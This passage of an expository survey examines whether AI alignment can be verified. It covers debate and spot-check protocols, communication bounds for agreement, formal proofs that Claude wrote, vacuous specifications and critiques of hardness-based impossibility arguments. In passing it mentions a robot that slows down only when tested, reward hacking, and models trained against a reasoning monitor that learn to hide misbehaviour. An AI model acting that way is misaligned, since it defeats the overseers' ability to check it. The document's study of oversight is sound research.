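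This protocol requires stable arguments, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps isn't stable. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.999 and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion's probability is only 0.37. An honest prover may therefore fail to establish a true claim if every argument for it needs many steps.

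### Spot checks instead of an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose the verdict on the contract can change only if more than 5% of the 10,000 answers do. To change it, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 500 answers, and 60 random checks miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of its answers, so it can't change them after learning which ones the verifier will check. It also has to prove that it asked the right questions, which is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers. Against provers limited to polynomial time, the number of human judgments is proportional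 to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the verdict.

One argument for requiring robustness is that human judges make mistakes, so a result that depends on one answer means little. This argument is reasonable for an overall grade but less so for safety rules. The rule "always not ward" is false if the robot enters the ward once, and a single clause can make a contract ruinous. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer protects against careless judges, but the verdict can still depend on one passage. For such requirements, an opponent that knows where to look is more useful than random checks.

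### How many messages agreement takes

All of these protocols assume that the judge knows what counts as a good answer. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures how many messages it takes to convey that knowledge.

In Nayebi's framework, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective gives each of D possible states a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different prior beliefs and different information about which state is actual. They exchange their expected scores and update their beliefs. They agree when, on every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

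Scott Aaronson studied the case of two agents and one objective in 2005. If they start from a common prior, they agree after O(1/(δε²)) messages, regardless of D. An agent's estimate is the average of the estimates it might hold after learning more, so new information never lowers the average of its square. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability above δ, a message raises that average by about δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the exchange has to end.

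Without a common prior, Nayebi's protocol needs at most

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

messages. The first term is the cost of building a common prior. While the agents disagree, every N or so messages let at least one of them rule out something it had thought possible. This can happen at most about D times per agent, which gives N²D messages per objective. The second term comes from applying Aaronson's result to every pair of agents and every objective.

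A situation with 30 yes-or-no features, such as "door 7 is open" or "a patient is in the corridor", has D = 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible states. For one human, one AI system and five objectives, with ε = δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 21.6 billion messages, ignoring constant factors. At one message per second, that would take 685 years. If the human and the AI system have a common prior, Aaronson's bound gives about 25,000 messages for all five objectives.

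Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which depend on the kind of protocol the agents may use. ν is the distance between the agents' priors, and it is 0.5 in the last column.

| Protocols | Bits needed in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) | 66 |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs sufficiently close together | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | 76 |
| Those that first build a common prior by a standard method, where each bit changes beliefs only by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | 10.7 billion |

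The result covering all possible protocols shows that agreeing on many objectives takes a lot of communication. It doesn't show the same for a large state space, because only the last bound contains D. If each of the billion states needed its own objective, any protocol would need about 14 billion bits in the worst case. Nayebi concludes that designers should agree on a short list of values instead of trying to encode all of them.

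These bounds are for worst-case objectives. If an objective is a weighted sum of the 30 features, with 10 bits per weight, then 300 bits specify the score of all billion states. How many bits it takes to convey human values therefore depends on how far they can be compressed, which the theorem does not establish.

### Whether this describes training on human feedback

Nayebi maps the framework onto reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's outputs and training moves the model toward the outputs they prefer. The framework's messages represent ratings and preferences, and its objectives are qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Several of the framework's premises fit this process poorly.

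The N² in the bounds comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. Training doesn't require the people who rate outputs to agree, so a developer can average their ratings, and the work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of raters. The agents in the framework also share the scoring function and disagree only about the state of the world. To represent a disagreement about values, the state has to include what people want. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the raters are right, since a model could bring it about by persuading them.

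Another difference is that a language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing before anyone rates its outputs. The lower bound still holds, because it counts bits from any source, but some of those bits can come from the existing writing instead of from raters. Training on 30 trillion tokens takes in hundreds of trillions of bits, far more than the 14 billion above. Few of those bits may concern the cases that matter, but they require no new human judgments.

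The framework is more realistic where it limits the agents' computing power. Agents that estimate each other's expectations by sampling can miss rare states. Nayebi proves that for some pairs of agents whose priors differ by ν, a protocol of this kind needs at least about 1/ν samples, and concludes that reward hacking (earning high reward in ways nobody wanted) is "globally inevitable". This lower bound is exponential in D only when ν is around e^(−D). With a billion states, an event that unlikely would practically never occur by chance. For an event with a probability of one in a million, about a million samples are enough, as with the lift in section 5. Rare states can still matter because an optimizer may seek out exactly those that the samples missed, but the theorem doesn't prove that optimizers do this.

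### A short test for a rational agent

In 2021, Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Anca Dragan and Scott Niekum reached a much more optimistic result on what they call value alignment verification. They ask how few questions a human needs to test whether an agent is aligned, which here means that every policy optimal for the agent's reward is also optimal for the human's.

For the delivery robot's single trip, the hospital only needs to ask whether the robot prefers the route around the ward to the one through it. If it does, its unknown ward penalty must exceed the threshold of 0.244 from section 6. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this test doesn't have to identify the reward, only determine whether it lies in an acceptable region.

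With 30 features, the agent's reward is a weighted sum with 30 unknown weights. A tester can work out all the weights by asking for the reward in 30 situations, each with a different one of the features and no others. The acceptable region is defined by linear inequalities in those weights, like the ones in section 2, so the tester then only has to check the weights against them. If the agent can only say which of two runs it prefers, the tester needs one question per non-redundant inequality. Under further conditions, a constant number of questions is enough to cover infinitely many environments.

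Thirty questions can replace a billion because of four assumptions:

- The agent is perfectly rational, so its reward determines what it does everywhere.
- Its reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows.
- The tester knows the human's reward, or at least which behavior is optimal for it.
- The agent's answers reflect the reward it acts on.

Without the first two, the agent could behave correctly in all but one of the 2^30 situations, and a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the exception. Without the last, it could pass the test and then act differently, like the robot in section 4 that moves slowly only when it is being tested. Brown and colleagues also propose heuristic tests based only on the agent's actions, but a misaligned agent can pass them.

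Trained neural networks satisfy none of these assumptions by default, so the result is best read as a design target. If developers could build a system whose behavior provably follows from a short, readable reward, a short test would be enough.

### Proofs that AI systems write

For ordinary software, an overseer can already accept a proof from an untrusted author. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

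The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes. Such a test can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10^150,000,000 files of up to 64 megabytes. Claude instead proved that, for every input below that size, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these programs and the work took a few weeks.

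The proofs are far too long to read. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, on the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), puts their total length at about 180 million lines. But the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small program that accepts only valid steps, checks them all. An overseer has to trust the kernel, the theorem statement and the mathematical model of the computer, but doesn't have to trust Claude's honesty or competence.

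The guarantee applies only within the model, which describes single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and an idealized version of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Both projects verify compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

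In general, no algorithm can decide whether a program ever crashes, and the question is coNP-hard even with limits on input size and running time. The proofs for the 123 libraries were still possible because people wrote those libraries to work, and somebody can usually explain why they do. Where a library had a bug, Claude could repair it and verify the repaired version. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not verify, so the 123 libraries are only the successes from a larger set.

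### Whether the specification says what was meant

"Never crashes" is an unusually convenient specification because it is the same for every library. It is also weak, since a decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the model.

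In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how wide this gap can be. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to simple programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using the method and prompt of an earlier study. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs included a condition that the result had to meet, and 1.9% referred to a condition defined in a separate specification. For programs without any such condition, the verifier mostly confirmed that they were well formed and would terminate.

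These numbers partly reflect the prompt, whose example contained no such condition. The 1.9% also leaves out programs that state a meaningful condition directly in the code. The result for the group's own system is more telling. That system rejects any program that doesn't refer to the separate specification, yet on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, the paper uses a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

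A specification can also guarantee too little because it assumes too much about the input. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, includes a task in which a number k may be as large as the number of distinct elements in a list. The model's specification required k to be strictly smaller. A program proved correct under that assumption could do anything when the two are equal. In the extreme case, no input satisfies the assumptions, so every program is provably correct.

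Several of these faults are open to mechanical tests. For LTL specifications, the costs are as follows:

| Test | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can any run satisfy the specification? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does every possible run satisfy it, so that it demands nothing? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a system satisfy it only vacuously, because some part plays no role? | At most one extra model-checking run per part, if each part occurs once |
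| Can any policy satisfy it in a hostile environment? | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A model can satisfy a rule vacuously, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the rule is "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot eventually stops", and the designer forgot to connect the alarm in the model. The model satisfies the rule because the alarm never sounds. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1999 how to detect this by replacing one part of the formula at a time. If the designer replaces "the robot eventually stops" with "false" and the model still passes, that part did not affect the result.

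For the richer languages of Dafny and Rocq, no algorithm can decide in general whether a specification is satisfiable or trivial, but examples can settle many cases. One input that meets the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other, and one wrong output that the specification rejects shows that it isn't trivial. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check for a reference to the separate specification, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. They also recommend an existing test that turns the specification into a program and runs it on known right and wrong answers.

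A specification can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. "Always not ward, and always eventually pharmacy" is satisfiable, it excludes many runs, and neither part is redundant. But it sets no deadline for the next pharmacy visit (section 4). To notice the problem, someone has to read the formula and know how long the patients can wait.

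## Does computational hardness show that alignment cannot be verified?

A designer can add a missing deadline to a specification once somebody notices it. Several papers argue that even a perfect specification wouldn't help an overseer, because checking an advanced system against it is impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment is a non-trivial property of a system's behavior, which means that some possible systems have it and others don't.
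2. Deciding whether a system has such a property is undecidable or, at best, intractable.
3. Therefore no overseer can certify that an advanced AI system is aligned.

### Rice's theorem and containment

The second premise usually rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

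The proof uses the halting problem from section 1. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a control program will ever take the hospital robot into the ward. To find out whether a program T halts, we could write a control program that runs T while the robot waits, then drives the robot into the ward once T halts. The robot enters the ward if and only if T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

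In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to the question of harm to humans and concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human. The paper drew wide attention when the journal version came out in 2021. The Max Planck Society gave its press release an even stronger title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

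The theorem is narrower than either title suggests. The proof rules out an algorithm that separates harmful runs from harmless ones without error, for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. An overseer who never switches the machine on prevents all harm but doesn't meet this definition. The *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, similarly says that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on the safety of future systems.

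### What the newer proofs establish

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe and highly capable AI is impossible on five separate grounds, one of which is that verifying safety is computationally hard. To prove this hardness, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if all 2^m inputs make the formula true, and deciding whether they do is coNP-complete.

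This reduction is correct, but it covers only error tolerances below 2^−m, because a formula that is false for a single input gives an error rate of exactly 2^−m. This threshold shrinks as m grows and is already below 10^−9 when m is 30, which contradicts Yao's claim that a realistic tolerance for high-stakes uses, such as 10^−9, falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. With 29 variables, the most for which the reduction covers a tolerance of 10^−9, a computer that checks a billion inputs a second can try all 537 million inputs in about half a second. For larger m, deciding exactly whether an error rate exceeds 10^−9 is still hard, but three billion random tests without a failure rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

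Yao tries to extend the impossibility results from zero tolerance to every positive tolerance with a further theorem, but the proof wrongly assumes that every policy with an error rate of at most ε also meets some stricter limit δ. A looser limit admits more policies. If the theorem were true, policies within the tolerance would have measure zero, and a random draw would practically never find one. But when Yao drew 50,000 random linear policies, 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

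In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that verification faces a trilemma, in which a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable verifier runs in polynomial time. For feedforward networks, the impossibility follows from the NP-hardness of network verification (section 8), assuming P ≠ NP. Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and precision are finite.

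The second barrier Agarwal describes is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, which would remain true even if P equaled NP. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the gap between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish classifiers with those two thresholds. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so the verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who can't see θ could distinguish the two classifiers by trying the input 0.05.

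The second barrier therefore limits testers who see only outputs and know little about how a system behaves on untested inputs. A verifier that can read the system may be able to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal's introduction gives the example of a proof that a sorting algorithm orders every possible list.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any one finite system is safe, but applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after a modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change, unless the system has stopped changing in any way that matters.

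One of the paper's examples contradicts this conclusion. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes its outputs for every input except 0. The modified program is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether it is safe is always right. Rice's theorem does make one question undecidable here, but only because that question includes programs whose current safety is unknown, whereas the conclusion is about programs already known to be safe.

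Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system can't solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises. It would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof checkers in section 9 are a counterexample, because they can confirm proofs about systems far more complex than they are.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the results of Alfonseca and colleagues, Yao and Agarwal alongside the standard theorems on temporal logic and neural networks. It also cites computational limits on filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The paper's claim is more modest than its title. Großmann grants that the verification theorems are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can guarantee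 alignment across open-ended deployment.

### Whether alignment is a property of behavior

Rice's theorem applies only to precisely defined properties that depend only on a program's behavior. Großmann gives reasons to doubt that alignment is such a property. People's values differ, conflict and change, and the consequences of an action depend on facts outside the system. For example, an AI system might help a drug company optimize a protein interaction, which seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar one. The system's behavior has not changed, but under a cautious definition of alignment, the help may no longer be acceptable.

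This is a gap in the first premise, but it doesn't help an overseer, who can't certify an undefined property either. In practice, the overseer has to choose a precise substitute, such as "never enter the ward", and the theorems apply to such substitutes.

### Certifying one system instead of every system

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a developer needs to certify only the program they deploy, and they can choose that program. Pearson (2016), reporting on the preprint for Motherboard, described this reply, saying that we may be able to build an algorithm that behaves properly even if we can't predict what an arbitrary one will do. Alfonseca answered that it wouldn't be feasible to make sure a superintelligent AI never harms humans, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

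A developer can enforce the ward rule on almost any controller. A small program between the controller and the motors can replace every move through the ward door with "wait", and can also send "wait" whenever the controller takes more than a second to respond. The robot then stays out of the ward whatever the controller does, even though no algorithm can decide for every controller whether it would enter the ward. Researchers call this shielding. It works only if the shield can recognize the ward door and the controller can't tamper with the shield.

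Another option is to restrict the programs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems only from machines that are guaranteed to halt and that work on a finite domain. Guaranteed halting would not be enough without the finite domain. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and then does something harmful if T has finished. The program always halts, but it is harmful for some n exactly when T eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program is ever harmful. If n has an upper limit, exhaustive search can decide this.

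Limiting the inputs makes the problem decidable but not necessarily practical to solve, since a program that reads 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a self-modifying system would also need a guarantee for every finite system it might become. A developer can avoid this by stopping the system after each change and checking the new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita lists this as a practical option, though it causes delays.

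The developer can also give up completeness and accept a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". Many compilers work this way. They reject some correct programs because they can't establish that those programs are safe, and programmers rewrite them until the compiler accepts them. A developer who needs only one system that passes can tolerate the rejection of some good ones. But a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound and useless, and how often a verifier reaches an answer on systems people want is an empirical question.

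Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all simple machines with a given number of internal states. No algorithm can identify it for every number of states. When they wrote in 2016, nobody knew the answer even for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but no one had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that the five-state champion is the record holder since 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. The example gives some support to both sides, because people can settle individual cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took decades even with only five states.

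### Worst cases and typical cases

For systems with limited memory and input, the argument depends on intractability instead of undecidability, and most intractability results are about worst cases. Satisfiability shows how different typical cases can be. Trying every assignment for n variables takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that people can often solve a particular problem faster than this, and that an algorithm from 1985 is faster on every formula with three-part clauses. Its running time grows roughly as 1.618^n.

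For the mapmaker's formula with 150 variables, that bound is about 2 × 10^31 steps, or 700 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A modern solver would normally solve it in less than a second. The solver guesses a value, such as "France is red", and works out what follows, such as "Spain can't be red". If this leaves a country without a color, the solver finds the guesses that caused the conflict and adds a clause forbidding that combination. One such clause can rule out a huge number of assignments that an exhaustive search would have tried separately.

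Even random formulas are often easy to solve. When each clause has three literals, the hardest formulas tend to have about 4.3 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, there are many solutions, and with far more, solvers quickly find contradictions. Network verifiers use similar shortcuts, which let several of them solve every satisfiability problem in the 2026 competition. But no theorem guarantees that a large trained network will be typical and easy to verify, and the experience so far comes from much smaller networks.

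### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the field's central hardness assumptions. The disproof is a useful test of how much we can infer about practice from such assumptions. ETH held that satisfiability with three-part clauses and n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. A stronger version, SETH, held that as clauses get longer, no algorithm does much better than 2^n. Researchers had used both assumptions to derive specific lower bounds for many other problems.

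Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of Claude found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The proof has a computer-checked version. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

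The refutation affects some hardness results but not others. A proof that a verification problem takes 2^(cn) steps if the hypothesis holds no longer gives a lower bound. NP-hardness rests only on reductions, so verifying neural networks is still NP-hard, and as Cook notes, nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for three-part clauses. Undecidability results don't depend on the hypothesis either.

If P ≠ PSPACE, then some safety properties of a fixed finite system have no polynomial verification procedure. They could still have quasipolynomial ones, like the new algorithms for games in section 4. The assumption is therefore not enough to establish Gumbau Mezquita's claim that some of these properties have no sub-exponential procedure.

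OpenAI's algorithm is slower than existing solvers on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the better of the algorithm's two versions just tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

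A simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which Cook quotes, helps explain how this is possible. For every ε above 0, it gives an algorithm that takes C(n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn) steps for n variables and m clauses. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 variables, 2^(εn) is only 1,024. But C and c depend on ε and can be large enough to cancel the gain at any realistic size.

A famous hardness assumption turned out to be false, but this didn't make any practical verifier faster. Solvers had already handled large industrial formulas for decades while most researchers still believed the assumption. Whether an overseer can check a particular system depends on how verification tools perform on systems of that size and kind, which growth rates alone can't determine.

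### When worst cases matter

Supporters of the impossibility argument reply that safety is about worst cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI, which optimizes average performance, with alignment, which must bound the worst outcomes under partly adversarial conditions. On this view, a score of 99.9% matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Großmann likewise defends worst-case analysis for anyone who wants general guarantees. Yao adds that a capable optimizer with the wrong goal would search for edge cases instead of encountering them by chance.

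These arguments concern the worst input to a system, whereas the hardness theorems concern the worst system a verifier might have to check. A sorting program, for example, must be right on its worst input, but verifying it is easy. An overseer has to worry about both kinds of worst case if something makes AI systems unusually hard to check. Someone who wants to hide a behavior could deliberately make a system hard to check, much as cryptographers deliberately construct hard problems. Training could also make a system hard to check by accident. Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal misbehavior.

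Even without concealment, developers don't build learned systems to be checked. The software libraries in section 9 were provable partly because somebody could usually explain why they worked, and nobody can do that for a large neural network. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, and that making it safe would require those same rules. This overstates the difficulty, since an overseer may need only a few prohibitions, as with the shield. But the shield works because a program can recognize the ward door, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a piece of advice will harm someone.

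Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification covers only highly restricted programs. In their view, a machine that takes in the state of the world and helps with epidemics or poverty can't be that restricted. They don't prove this, but the claim is consistent with the narrow guarantees that current tools can give for language models (section 8).

Rare failures are the other serious concern, because they add up. Yao considers a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion. It would fail every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 times a year, and a million copies would together fail once a second. Yao calls such failures catastrophic, but the paper defines the error rate to include every unsafe output, however minor.

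For all the copies together to average no more than one failure a year, a developer would need an error rate of about 3 × 10^−17. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 9.5 × 10^16 decisions without a failure, as many as the million copies make in three years. The ratio is the same at any scale: to show by testing alone that a fleet will average at most one failure over some period, a developer must first run it without failure for about three times as long, in conditions that resemble real use.

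A developer can reduce the burden by concentrating on the decisions that could cause serious harm. Nayebi similarly recommends, based on the result on rare states in section 9, directing oversight at safety-critical cases instead of covering everything evenly. If one decision in a million could cause serious harm, the million copies make 1,000 such decisions every second. People couldn't review that many, but a shield could check each one if the developer can specify in advance how to recognize them.
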